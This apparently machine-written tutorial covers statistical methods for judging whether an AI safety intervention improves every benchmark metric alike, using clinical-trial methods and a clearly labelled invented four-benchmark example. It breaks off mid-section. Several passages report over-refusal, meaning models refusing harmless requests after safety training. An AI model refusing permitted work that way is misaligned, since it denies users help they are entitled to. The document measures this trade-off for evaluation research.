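# Testing whether a safety intervention improves every evaluation metric alike: standardised effects and global tests for AI benchmark suites

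## Four questions that one average score confuses

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to an AI language model, or to the instructions it receives, so that the model behaves more safely. It can be extra training on examples of good refusals or a paragraph added to the prompt. Researchers usually test such a change with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts or questions, called items. The model answers each item, and researchers score the answers with an answer key or a judge, which is a second language model or a classifier. The resulting number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, is a metric. Each benchmark covers one kind of behaviour, so developers run several, which together form a suite.

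Drug trial statisticians had to decide whether a treatment improves a set of outcomes long before AI researchers had to do the same for benchmark suites. They have methods for putting different outcomes on one scale, for pooling the evidence from all of them into a single test of benefit, and for testing whether a treatment affects all of them equally. How well these methods apply to AI depends on what the suite contains.

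Most safety suites mix behaviours that can conflict. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) evaluates its trained models on three sets of harmful prompts and three sets of harmless ones, two of them worded like attacks. The harmless sets test for over-refusal, which is a model's refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models show pronounced over-refusal after safety training. An intervention that raises some metrics and lowers others is therefore not unusual.

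Researchers still often report an average. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 models on five benchmarks and gave each equal weight in the average, so 100 obviously unsafe prompts count as much as 58,492 questions about social bias. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists later results from the same suite, in which xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1. It scored 0.92 or higher on four of the benchmarks but 0.40 on HarmBench, which covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards).

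Averages of changes have the same weakness. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports an "Avg" that is the mean of two rates, successful attacks on harmful benchmarks and refusals on harmless ones. An intervention that cut the first by 15 points and raised the second by 15 would leave this average unchanged. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, argues against basing release decisions on any single composite safety score. The composite in that study had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

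Clinical trials came to need several outcomes partly because illnesses have several effects. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022), gives the example of migraine, where a drug may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea or sensitivity to light. Combining outcomes can also increase statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Ristl, Urach and colleagues note in *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations* that this can reveal an effect with fewer patients, which matters most in rare diseases. They add that a combined analysis supports only an overall conclusion, and that the effects behind it may differ in size or even direction.

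### Effects, standard errors and pairing

A suite has K benchmarks, each oriented so that a higher score is better. The true effect of the intervention on metric k, written δₖ, is the score after the intervention minus the score before it, measured on an unlimited supply of items of the same kind. A benchmark with n items gives an estimate of this effect, δ̂ₖ. The standard error, sₖ, measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true effect because of random sampling. The interval from δ̂ₖ − 1.96sₖ to δ̂ₖ + 1.96sₖ contains the true effect roughly 95% of the time.

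This assumes an interest in more than the specific questions in the benchmark. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on those fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on similar questions in general. The standard errors here are for generalized accuracy.

A null hypothesis is the statement an analyst tries to refute. The simplest is that δₖ is zero. The z-value, zₖ = δ̂ₖ/sₖ, is the estimate divided by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. With more than about 100 items, a z-value beyond 1.96 in either direction gives a two-sided p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold. A one-sided test counts only results in the direction of benefit, and the FDA usually uses a threshold of 0.025 for such tests.

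The size of a difference is a poor guide to its z-value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compares two fictional models. One leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 items and trails by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark of 164 items, but only the mathematics difference is distinguishable from chance.

Both versions of the model should answer the same items, and the analysis should use the change on each item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, the gap may only mean that last year's questions were easier. On identical papers the same gap is stronger evidence. In symbols, the variance of a difference is

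Var(after − before) = Var(after) + Var(before) − 2 Cov(after, before)

and the covariance is positive when the two versions find the same items hard. For two models that each solve about half of a 164-item coding benchmark, Wang puts the smallest gap that reaches p < 0.05 at 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Averaging many answers to each question as well brings it down to between 2 and 4.

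For items scored simply as good or bad, the paired standard error needs only two counts. Let b be the number of items that went from bad to good, and c the number that went from good to bad. Each item then contributes a difference of +1, −1 or 0. The differences add up to b − c, and their squares add up to b + c. The estimated effect is (b − c)/n. The variance of the differences is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

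s = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Items on which nothing changed enter only through n.

### An invented example

The following intervention and its numbers are invented. A developer trains a model to be safer and runs four benchmarks before and after the training, using the same items both times. "Gained" counts the items that went from bad to good, and "lost" counts those that went from good to bad.

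| Metric | Items | Before | After | Gained | Lost | Effect (points) | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | 400 | 70% | 82% | 60 | 12 | +12 | 2.03 | 5.90 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 300 | 50% | 60% | 54 | 24 | +10 | 2.89 | 3.46 |
| Truthfulness | 800 | 60% | 62% | 56 | 40 | +2 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Answering harmless requests | 500 | 90% | 85% | 10 | 35 | −5 | 1.32 | −3.78 |

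For harmful-request refusal, b + c is 72 and (b − c)²/n is 48²/400, or 5.76. The standard error is therefore √(72 − 5.76)/400, or 2.03 percentage points. If the two runs were treated as using different items, the standard error would be 2.99 points and the z-value about 4.0. Pairing matters more for truthfulness, where the unpaired z-value would be only 0.8.

The test used here is a close relative of the McNemar test, the standard test for yes-or-no data in matched pairs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) applies it to 161 myeloma patients, of whom 65 were in complete response before a further course of therapy and 75 after it. Sixteen patients gained that status and six lost it, and the test uses only those 22: z = (16 − 6)/√22 = 2.13, p = 0.033. McNemar's formula omits the term (b − c)²/n because it computes the standard error as though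 the null hypothesis were true. For the invented suite it gives 5.66, 3.40, 1.63 and −3.73, which would change no conclusion.

The z-values in the table rest on two assumptions. The first is that the two models are fixed, so the z-values leave out the variation that would appear if the developer repeated the training with another random seed. The second is that the four item sets are sampled independently, so the sampling error on one benchmark is uncorrelated with the sampling error on another. In general, a covariance matrix V describes how the estimates vary together. Its entry Vⱼₖ is the covariance of δ̂ⱼ and δ̂ₖ, and its diagonal holds the squared standard errors sₖ². Under the two assumptions, every off-diagonal entry is zero. This is rarely true in a clinical trial, because each patient contributes a measurement on every outcome.

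### Any effect, overall benefit, benefit everywhere, equal benefit

"Did the intervention work?" can mean at least four things once there are several metrics.

1. Is there any effect on any metric? The null hypothesis is that every δₖ is zero, and the alternative is that at least one is not, in whichever direction.
2. Is there benefit overall? The null hypothesis is again that every δₖ is zero, but the alternative is one-directional: no δₖ is negative and at least one is positive.
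3. Is there benefit on every metric? Here the null hypothesis is that at least one δₖ is zero or negative, and the alternative is that all are positive.
4. Is the benefit the same size on every metric? The null hypothesis is δ₁ = δ₂ = … = δ_K, and the alternative is that at least two of them differ.

Tamhane and Dmitrienko (2010), in *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, formulate overall benefit and benefit on every outcome in this way. They also cover trials where a gain on a single outcome is enough for success, and trials that require a gain on one outcome with no material loss on the rest. They do not include equal benefit across outcomes as a goal, presumably because a drug that relieves pain more than nausea is still useful.

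If an intervention truly helps on one metric and harms another, neither the one-directional alternative nor its null hypothesis is true. In practice, analysts compute a weighted average of the effects and read a positive value as overall benefit, so when the effects are mixed, the conclusion depends on the weights. The table below uses the unweighted average of two metrics and assumes that the true effects are known.

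| True effects (points) | Average | Any effect? | Average benefit? | Benefit on both? | Same size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 and −2 | +5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| +9 and +1 | +5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| +5 and +5 | +5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| +8 and −8 | 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| −5 and −5 | −5 | yes | no | no | yes |

The first three interventions have the same average. Benefit on both metrics guarantees a positive average, and a positive average guarantees that there is some effect, but neither converse holds. Whether the effects are equal is a separate question, since an intervention can do equal harm on every metric. An intervention "improves every metric alike" only if it benefits every metric by the same amount, and only the intervention with +5 and +5 does so. If the effects are equal, a positive average is enough to establish benefit on every metric, which makes assuming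 equality attractive to anyone who wants to report one number.

The answers can also differ because we have estimates rather than true effects. Suppose two independent metrics each have an estimated effect of +3 with a standard error of 2. Neither effect is significant alone (z = 1.5), but their average has a standard error of 1.41 and is significant (z = 2.12), so there is evidence of benefit overall. If the estimates are instead +4 and +3 with standard errors of 1.9, the first is significant (z = 2.1) and the second is not (z = 1.6). Their difference is 1 point with a standard error of 2.7, so there is no evidence that the effects differ, and it would be a mistake to report that the intervention works on one metric only. Estimates of +12 and +4 with standard errors of 1 give very strong evidence both that the intervention helps on each metric and that its effects are unequal (z = 5.7).

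Testing for equal improvement also reverses the usual burden of proof, because a developer who hopes for equal improvement is hoping that the null hypothesis is true. As the FDA warns in its guidance, failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish it, since the sample may be too small to detect a difference.

The intervention clearly has some effect in the invented suite. Testing four metrics does make a false positive more likely. The FDA calculates that the risk of at least one false finding of benefit rises from 2.5% with one outcome to about 5% with two independent outcomes and 22% with ten. With four, the risk is a little under 10%. But three of the four effects remain significant even if we divide the two-sided threshold of 0.05 by four, which requires a z-value beyond 2.50.

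The average score rises from 67.5% to 72.25%. Its variance is the sum of all the entries of V divided by K², which gives a standard error of 0.99 points and a z-value of 4.8. A developer could publish this as a clear safety gain and would be right about the plain average. But the gain depends on giving each metric a quarter of the weight. Answering harmless requests fell by 5 points while the other three metrics rose by 8 on average, so the average falls once harmless requests carry more than about 62% of the weight. That weighting could be reasonable for a product whose users mostly ask harmless things.

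The intervention did not improve every metric. The model became measurably worse at answering harmless requests, and the gain in truthfulness could be due to chance (two-sided p = 0.10).

The four effects also cannot be equal, given strong evidence that two metrics rose and another fell. Changing the units cannot make them equal, because dividing an effect by a positive number never changes its sign. It is harder to judge whether the three metrics that rose improved equally. They gained 12, 10 and 2 points from starting scores of 70%, 50% and 60%, and whether a 12-point gain from 70% equals a 10-point gain from 50% depends on the scale.

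## Putting effects from different benchmarks on one scale

Percentage points are the simplest scale for comparing benchmarks. Outcomes in clinical trials often have no shared unit, so the analyst has to choose a common scale. Kennedy, Kangovi and Mitra (2017), in *Estimating scaled treatment effects with multiple outcomes*, analysed a trial in which community health workers supported patients with chronic diseases. The trial's outcomes were cigarettes smoked per day, blood pressure, HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) and body mass index.

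### Dividing by a standard deviation

The usual unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. Cohen's d is the treated mean m₁ minus the untreated mean m₀, divided by an SD that pools both groups:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the SDs of the two groups, and n₁ and n₀ are their sizes. A d of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by half an SD. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In *Spark-LLM-Eval*, Mitra (2026) includes d in a tool for evaluating language models and cites the same thresholds.

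In small samples, d tends to be slightly too large. Hedges' g corrects this by multiplying d by roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total sample size. The factor is 0.96 for 20 patients and almost 1 for a benchmark with hundreds of items.

A third measure, Glass's Δ, uses only the SD of the untreated group. *Standardized mean differences in meta-analysis*, a 2024 tutorial, gives the reason: a treatment may change how much patients vary, and that change should not influence the estimated effect. Kennedy and colleagues make the same choice. They define the effect through potential outcomes, which are the values a patient would have with and without the treatment. If Yₖ¹ is the value of outcome k with treatment and Yₖ⁰ the value without it, the scaled effect is

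ψₖ = E(Yₖ¹ − Yₖ⁰) / SD(Yₖ⁰)

where E is the average over all patients and the superscripts are labels, not powers. They recommend this unit when the untreated condition is a meaningful reference point, such as standard care.

In the health-worker trial, the scaled effects were −0.22 for cigarettes, −0.08 for HbA1c, +0.02 for body mass index and +0.09 for blood pressure, where negative numbers are improvements. Only the effect on cigarettes had a 95% interval that excluded zero. The effects are in SDs of patients' changes over six months, because the trial recorded every outcome as a change.

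In a clinical trial, analysts see each patient's outcome either with treatment or without it, but not both, and randomisation lets them estimate the average of the outcome they don't see. On a benchmark, they can see both outcomes for each item if the model answers the same items before and after the intervention.

Means and SDs can mislead when a few extreme values dominate, so Kennedy and colleagues also define a version with medians:

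ψₖ(median) = [median(Yₖ¹) − median(Yₖ⁰)] / IQR(Yₖ⁰)

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. This version may suit a benchmark on which a judge gives finely graded ratings, but it doesn't work for items scored only as pass or fail. In the invented suite, the effect on harmful-request refusal would be 0, because the median item is a pass both before and after training. Jailbreak resistance starts at exactly 50%, where their definition makes the median a fail, so its effect would be 1. For harmless requests the effect is undefined, because more than three quarters of the items pass at baseline, which makes the IQR zero.

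### Scales for passes and failures

Pass rates also allow a comparison of odds. The odds of passing are p/(1 − p), so a 90% pass rate means odds of 9 to 1. With p₀ as the pass rate before the intervention and p₁ as the rate after it, the log odds ratio is

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

One argument for the log-odds scale assumes that a model's hidden tendency to behave safely varies from item to item, and that the model passes an item when this tendency exceeds some threshold. If the tendency follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution, an intervention that shifts the whole curve by a fixed amount also shifts the log odds of passing by a fixed amount, wherever the threshold lies. Item response models, which estimate a difficulty for each item, use a similar idea.

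Log odds also treat passes and failures symmetrically, so log odds ratios rank gains the same way whichever the analyst counts. Simple ratios can give different rankings. In the invented suite, the pass rate grew by a factor of 1.17 on harmful-request refusal and 1.20 on jailbreak resistance, which makes the jailbreak gain look larger. But failures fell by 40% on harmful-request refusal and only 20% on jailbreak resistance, so the refusal gain looks larger when the analyst counts failures.

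The Mann-Whitney difference needs only an ordering of better and worse results. *The Mean Vertigo Score (MVS) Outcome Scale and Its Use*, a study of dizziness treatments, uses the closely related Mann-Whitney effect, which is the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient is better off than a randomly chosen comparison patient, with ties counting as half. It gives 0.56 as a small advantage, 0.64 as a medium one and 0.71 as a large one. Doubling the effect and subtracting 1 gives the Mann-Whitney difference:

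P(treated better) − P(treated worse)

For passes and failures, the Mann-Whitney difference is p₁(1 − p₀) − p₀(1 − p₁), which simplifies to p₁ − p₀, the change in pass rate. It becomes useful when a judge rates answers from 1 to 5 and we don't know whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

The table shows the invented suite on each scale. The "item changes" column divides by the SD of the changes on individual items.

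| Metric | Before → after | Points | ÷ baseline SD | ÷ pooled SD | ÷ SD of item changes | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-request refusal | 70% → 82% | +12 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 50% → 60% | +10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Truthfulness | 60% → 62% | +2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90% → 85% | −5 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.46 |

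The loss on harmless requests is half the jailbreak gain in percentage points, five sixths of it in baseline SDs, and larger than it in log odds. The loss is larger in log odds because failures on harmless requests rose by half, from 10% to 15%, while failures on jailbreaks fell by only a fifth. The two largest gains also differ more in log odds than in percentage points. Harmful-request refusal improved 1.2 times as much as jailbreak resistance in points, but about 1.65 times as much in log odds.

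Whether effects are "alike" depends on the scale. Suppose an intervention raises one metric from 50% to 55% and another from 90% to 95%. The effects are equal in percentage points, but the log odds ratios are 0.20 and 0.75. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many more requests in a hundred will get a good response, while log odds are better for measuring how far the model's underlying tendency moved, provided the logistic assumption is reasonable. Analysts should choose the scale before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the one on which the effects look most similar gives little evidence that they are alike.

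### The choice of denominator

The baseline and pooled SDs differ little in the invented suite, and only because the pooled SD includes the "after" scores. Pooling makes the gain on harmful-request refusal look slightly larger because those scores became less spread out as the pass rate approached 100%. It makes the loss on harmless requests look smaller because those scores became more spread out as the pass rate fell further from 100%. Using the baseline SD avoids this and puts the effects of several interventions on the same model on a common scale.

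Trials have a further option, the residual SD, which is the spread that remains after a regression has used patients' initial scores to predict their final ones. Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized effect sizes are far from "Standardized"*, set out how the candidates are related. If ρ is the correlation between initial and final scores, and the scores are equally spread at both times, then

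SD of changes = SD of scores × √(2(1 − ρ))

residual SD = SD of scores × √(1 − ρ²)

If baseline and final scores have a correlation of 0.8, an effect of 0.50 in SDs of the final scores becomes 0.79 in SDs of the changes and 0.83 in residual SDs, for the same treatment and patients. Harrer and colleagues applied several methods to the same large set of depression trials, and the estimated benefit of psychotherapy over control conditions ranged from 0.65 to 1.24 depending on the method.

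The three SD columns in the invented suite are similar partly by coincidence. For harmful-request refusal and jailbreak resistance, the correlation between an item's results before and after training is about 0.5, the value at which changes and scores are equally spread. For truthfulness the correlation is about 0.75, so changes are less spread than scores, and dividing by the SD of the changes raises the effect from 0.04 to 0.06.

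The same change in score can give different effects when it is divided by the SD of item changes. On jailbreak resistance, 54 items improved and 24 got worse, so the score rose by 10 points and the effect was 0.20 SDs. If 30 items had improved and none had got worse, the score would have risen by the same amount, but the effect would have been 0.33 SDs. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a practical guide for researchers, cites the objection that correlated measurements make an effect easier to detect without making it larger. The SD of item changes is a poor unit for comparing effect sizes across benchmarks, though it belongs in the standard error, where pairing improves precision.

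### What the spread of a benchmark measures

In a blood pressure trial, the SD measures how much patients differ, which cannot be inferred from the mean. An effect of half an SD is large relative to those differences. This rationale for standardising effects is much weaker for benchmarks.

If every item is scored 0 or 1, the SD is √(p(1 − p)), which depends only on the pass rate p. It is 0.50 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.30 at 90% and about 0.10 at 99%. Dividing by the SD therefore only reweights percentage points according to the starting score. A one-point gain is worth 0.02 SDs at 50% and 0.10 SDs at 99%, regardless of what the items test.

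The maximum score also limits how large a positive effect can be. A metric that starts at p can rise by at most 1 − p, which equals √((1 − p)/p) baseline SDs. In the invented suite, the largest possible gains are 0.65 SDs for harmful-request refusal, 1.00 for jailbreak resistance, 0.82 for truthfulness and 0.33 for harmless requests. No intervention could produce an equal effect of 0.4 on all four, because the score on harmless requests cannot rise that far. That score could, however, fall by up to 3 SDs.

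Log odds have no upper limit, but they magnify differences near 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. That may be appropriate if each failure could be catastrophic, since going from 99% to 99.9% cuts failures by a factor of ten. But a few mistakes by a judge can then dominate the result.

These ceilings already obscure differences between methods. *SimGuide* (2026) makes five comparisons between methods of giving an AI agent information about a user's preferences. Its benchmark distinguished the methods in all five comparisons on Llama 3.3 70B, in three on GPT-4o and in only two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often had perfect scores. Harder tasks might reveal further differences.

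Akhtar and colleagues devised an index of this problem, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives as exp(−R²), where R is a score gap among the top models divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the benchmark barely separates the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that older benchmarks are more saturated and that the top models' scores are less compressed on benchmarks with more items. More items make small gaps easier to detect, but models near a perfect score still have little room to improve.

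Scores on medical questionnaires also have upper and lower limits. In *Comparison of statistical methods for the analysis of patient-reported outcomes (PROs)*, Qian, Walters and Jacques (2025) applied ten statistical methods to a health survey whose scores run from 0 to 100. They converted all the results to standardised effects, because a difference in means and an odds ratio are not directly comparable, but the methods still did not all agree.

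The spread of scores on a benchmark also depends on how its creators chose the items. Gringras built one metric from 250 XSTest prompts, half safe and half unsafe, and 250 prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. A different mixture would have changed the starting score, and therefore the SD, even with the same models.

Adding easy items to the invented jailbreak benchmark shrinks every measure of effect size in the table, even though the model's behaviour on the original items is the same. Suppose the developer adds 300 items that the model passes both before and after training. The score now rises from 75% to 80%, a gain of 5 points instead of 10. The effect falls from 0.20 to 0.12 baseline SDs, and the log odds ratio falls from 0.41 to 0.29. The z-value falls only from 3.46 to 3.43, because the model's results changed on the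 same 78 items.

The standardised effect also depends on the number of answers per item. Suppose the model resists half of the jailbreaks 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. With one answer per item, the SD of the item scores is 0.5. If the developer averages many answers to each item, the scores settle near 0.2 and 0.8, and the SD falls to 0.3. A gain of 10 points then equals 0.33 SDs instead of 0.20, although only the number of answers has changed.

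Researchers running a clinical trial also choose whether to recruit patients with mild or severe illness, and a narrower group has a smaller SD. But the patients in a trial usually represent some population that doctors treat. The items in a safety benchmark often come from whatever attacks and questions its creators could collect, so their spread may not reflect any population of users.

### Estimating how the scales relate

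Some statisticians object to standardisation even for trials. *Simultaneous synthesis of treatment effects and mapping to a common scale* (Ades, Lu and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants for social anxiety, which used nine rating scales. Nineteen of the trials used the 144-point Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale, and its SD in those trials ranged from 16.1 to 35.5.

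Two of these trials illustrate the problem. In one, the drug lowered anxiety by 13.3 points more than placebo did, and the SD was 17.8. In the other, the difference was 13.8 points and the SD was 28.7. Dividing each difference by its SD gives standardised effects of 0.75 and 0.48, so the trial with the slightly larger difference in points has a much smaller standardised effect.

Their other main objection is to the assumption that all the rating scales respond equally to treatment, which would be true if each scale were the same measurement in different units. But a short questionnaire is usually less reliable than a long one, and some questionnaires cover symptoms that the drug affects less, so equal standardised effects would be surprising even if the drug worked as intended.

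Ades and colleagues propose to estimate the relationships between scales instead of assuming them. Their simpler model says that the treatment effects on two scales, h and k, have the same ratio in every trial:

effect on k = βₕₖ × effect on h

The more flexible model lets the ratio vary somewhat from trial to trial. Nine scales form 36 pairs, but the model needs only eight basic ratios, because the A-to-C ratio follows from the A-to-B and B-to-C ratios. In this model, one point on the Liebowitz scale corresponds to about 0.045 points on a seven-point scale of overall severity. With these ratios, analysts can report the drug's effect in the units of whichever scale they prefer.

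The same models also work on standardised effects, so they can be used to test the usual assumption that these effects are equal within a trial. In a model that fits well, the residual deviance, a measure of misfit, should be close to the number of observations, here 88. Assuming equal effects gave 206, a poor fit. Allowing fixed ratios other than 1 reduced the deviance to 166, and allowing the ratios to vary reduced it to 87. In the original units, the deviance was 112 with fixed ratios and 79 with varying ratios, so dividing by each trial's SD added noise.

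To use this method on safety benchmarks, researchers would need results from many interventions, with enough overlap in the benchmarks tested to link every benchmark to the others. If they had only one intervention, and it raised one jailbreak benchmark by 10 points and another by 5, they couldn't tell whether the second benchmark is less responsive or the intervention works less well on that benchmark's attacks. Results from other interventions could show whether a ratio of two to one is typical. "Alike" could then mean that an intervention moves both benchmarks in their usual proportion.

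The method also assumes that a larger effect on one scale comes with larger effects on the others. Ades, Kounali and Lu state this key assumption in a conference abstract in the *Proceedings of Patient Reported Outcome Measure's (PROMs) Conference Oxford 2017*. Several jailbreak benchmarks might satisfy it. Measures of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones often will not, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal). A ratio between these two effects would describe a trade-off rather than relate two measurements of the same benefit.

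A simpler remedy is to use the same SD for every study that reports a given scale. *Synthesis of depression outcomes reported on different scales* (Downing, Welton and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 161 studies of depression drugs. Using an average SD for each rating scale produced more consistent effects across studies than using each study's own SD. A model based on ratios of average scores performed even better, which suggests the drugs reduce symptoms by a proportion rather than a fixed number of points.

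Developers could similarly fix a reference SD for each benchmark, perhaps the SD of scores across a standard set of models. The unit would then stay the same when the baseline model changed. It would reflect how much models differ, which is arguably easier to interpret than how much items differ, but its size would depend on which models were in the set.

### The same questions in two formats

No choice of denominator helps if scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Gringras tested for this by giving five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Each model answered every item in each format twice, once directly and once through a scaffold (software that makes several calls to the model), for a total of 4,400 records. In the scaffold, three calls each saw the full question and a fourth combined their answers. The format had a large effect on scores,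 while the scaffold had little effect overall.

The items came from a test of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion), the social bias benchmark BBQ, and TruthfulQA. Items for comparison came from a test of factual recall about AI and the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. The last two columns below convert the published rates, using the multiple-choice standard deviation as the baseline.

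| Benchmark | Items | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) | ÷ baseline SD | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 | 0.21 | 2.0 |
| AI factual recall | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 | −0.26 | −0.60 |

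These gaps do not measure the effect of format alone, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a judge model scored the open-ended ones. Some open-ended MMLU questions may also have been harder because they lacked information from the options. Three of these questions still referred to the missing options, and removing them reduced the gap in the direct condition from 8.8 points to 6.0. The experiment therefore compares two complete ways of measuring behaviour, and does not show that models are less biased or less sycophantic when they write freely.

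Even so, the results rule out a single conversion between formats. The gap is positive on three benchmarks, negative on MMLU and close to zero on factual recall. It also varies between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% with multiple-choice questions and 75.0% with open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0%. The best of the five models was GPT-5.2 in one format and Opus in the other. A developer who chose a different format would start safety training with a different baseline, SD and room for improvement.

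On BBQ, a ceiling narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 6.7 points in the multiple-choice format to 2.5 points in the open-ended one, where every model scored at least 97.5%. The BBQ gap is only a quarter as large as the sycophancy gap in points, but more than twice as large in log odds. This ranking depends on very few answers. Only about five of the 600 open-ended BBQ responses failed, and two more failures would have reduced the log odds ratio from 2.0 to 1.6 while changing the gap by just 0.3 points.

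## Global tests that pool the evidence for benefit

Once the effects are on a suitable scale, an analyst can combine them in a global test, a single significance test that uses every outcome. The null hypothesis is that the treatment affects none of the outcomes. Many tests share this null hypothesis but differ in which departures from it they detect well.

### Hotelling's T-squared

The classical way to compare two groups on several measurements at once is Hotelling's T-squared. With δ̂ as the column of estimated effects, δ̂′ as the same list written as a row, and V as the covariance matrix of the estimates,

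T² = δ̂′ V⁻¹ δ̂

If the estimates are independent, T² is the sum of the squared z-values. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom when the null hypothesis is true, so the 5% threshold for four outcomes is 9.49.

Squaring removes the signs, so T² is as sensitive to harm as to benefit. In the invented suite, T² is about 64, far above the threshold. It would have the same value if the first three metrics had fallen and the model had become better at answering harmless requests. T² therefore tests only whether there is any effect, a question that *Global Assessment Variables*, a handbook chapter on trials with several outcomes, calls "directionless".

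T² is also poor at detecting small improvements on every metric. Suppose four independent metrics each have a z-value of 1.5. T² is 9.0, which is not significant. But the z-values sum to 6, with a standard error of √4 = 2, so a test of the sum gives z = 3.0 and a one-sided p-value of 0.001. The threshold for T² has to allow for chance results in every direction, and only one of the 16 possible combinations of signs is a gain on all four metrics. Tamhane and Logan (2003) note this lack of power against one-sided alternatives in *Multiple Endpoints*, a review of methods for trials.

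They also describe Follmann's fix, which requires T² to be significant at twice the usual level and the sum of the effects to be positive. The invented suite would pass that test too, because its gains add up to more than its loss.

### O'Brien's rank-sum test

In *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints*, O'Brien (1984) wanted more power for cases where one treatment is better on every outcome. The paper compares T² and separate corrected tests with three alternatives, the simplest of which is a rank-sum test. The analyst pools the patients from both groups and ranks them on each outcome, with higher ranks for better results. The analyst then adds up each patient's ranks and compares the totals in the two groups with an ordinary t-test. For example, a patient who ranks 60th on pain and 80th on mobility has a total of 140.

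Ranks have no units, and extreme values have little influence on them. In O'Brien's simulations, the rank-based test had relatively good power and kept the false positive rate close to its nominal level, so O'Brien recommended it for general use.

*Riluzole for Degenerative Cervical Myelopathy* applied a modified version of the test to five outcomes in a trial of riluzole in patients with a compressed spinal cord in the neck. After a year, the median rank total was 744 with riluzole and 701 with placebo. The t-value of 2.06 narrowly exceeded the significance threshold of 1.97. The differences on all five outcomes favoured riluzole, but the pooled Mann-Whitney difference was only 0.08, which means a treated patient had a 54% chance of doing better than a placebo patient.

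This test needs units that have a result on every outcome. Patients do, but a benchmark item has a result on only one benchmark, and adding the rank of a jailbreak prompt to the rank of a factual question would be meaningless. The test could instead use models as the units. If researchers applied an intervention to 20 models and left 20 comparable models alone, they could rank all 40 on every metric, add up each model's ranks, and compare the totals between the two groups.

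### O'Brien's least squares tests

O'Brien's other two tests assume that the standardised effect has the same value, λ, on every outcome. This reduces the number of unknown effects from K to one, so the null hypothesis becomes λ = 0 and the alternative becomes λ > 0.

The ordinary least squares (OLS) test estimates λ by the plain average of the standardised effects and divides it by its standard error. The result is

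t_OLS = (t₁ + … + t_K) / √(sum of all entries of R)

where tₖ is the t-value for outcome k, which in large samples is the same as its z-value. R is the correlation matrix of the outcomes, with ones on the diagonal and the correlations everywhere else. For independent outcomes the denominator is √K. For perfectly correlated outcomes it is K, so the pooled t-value is just the average of the individual ones and pooling gains nothing.

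Tamhane and Dmitrienko work through an osteoarthritis trial with 178 patients and two outcomes, pain and physical function. The t-values were 1.67 and 2.18, and the correlation was 0.36. This gives a pooled value of 3.85/√2.72 = 2.33, with a one-sided p-value of 0.011. Neither outcome would have been significant alone if the analyst had split the one-sided threshold of 0.025 between them. Tamhane and Dmitrienko add that the pooled result would not have been significant if the correlation had been above 0.91, because the two outcomes would then have been close to duplicates.

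The OLS test has the most power when its assumption is true. In *On O’Brien’s OLS and GLS Tests for Multiple Endpoints*, Logan and Tamhane simulated trials with four outcomes, some of which improved by a fixed amount while the rest did not change.

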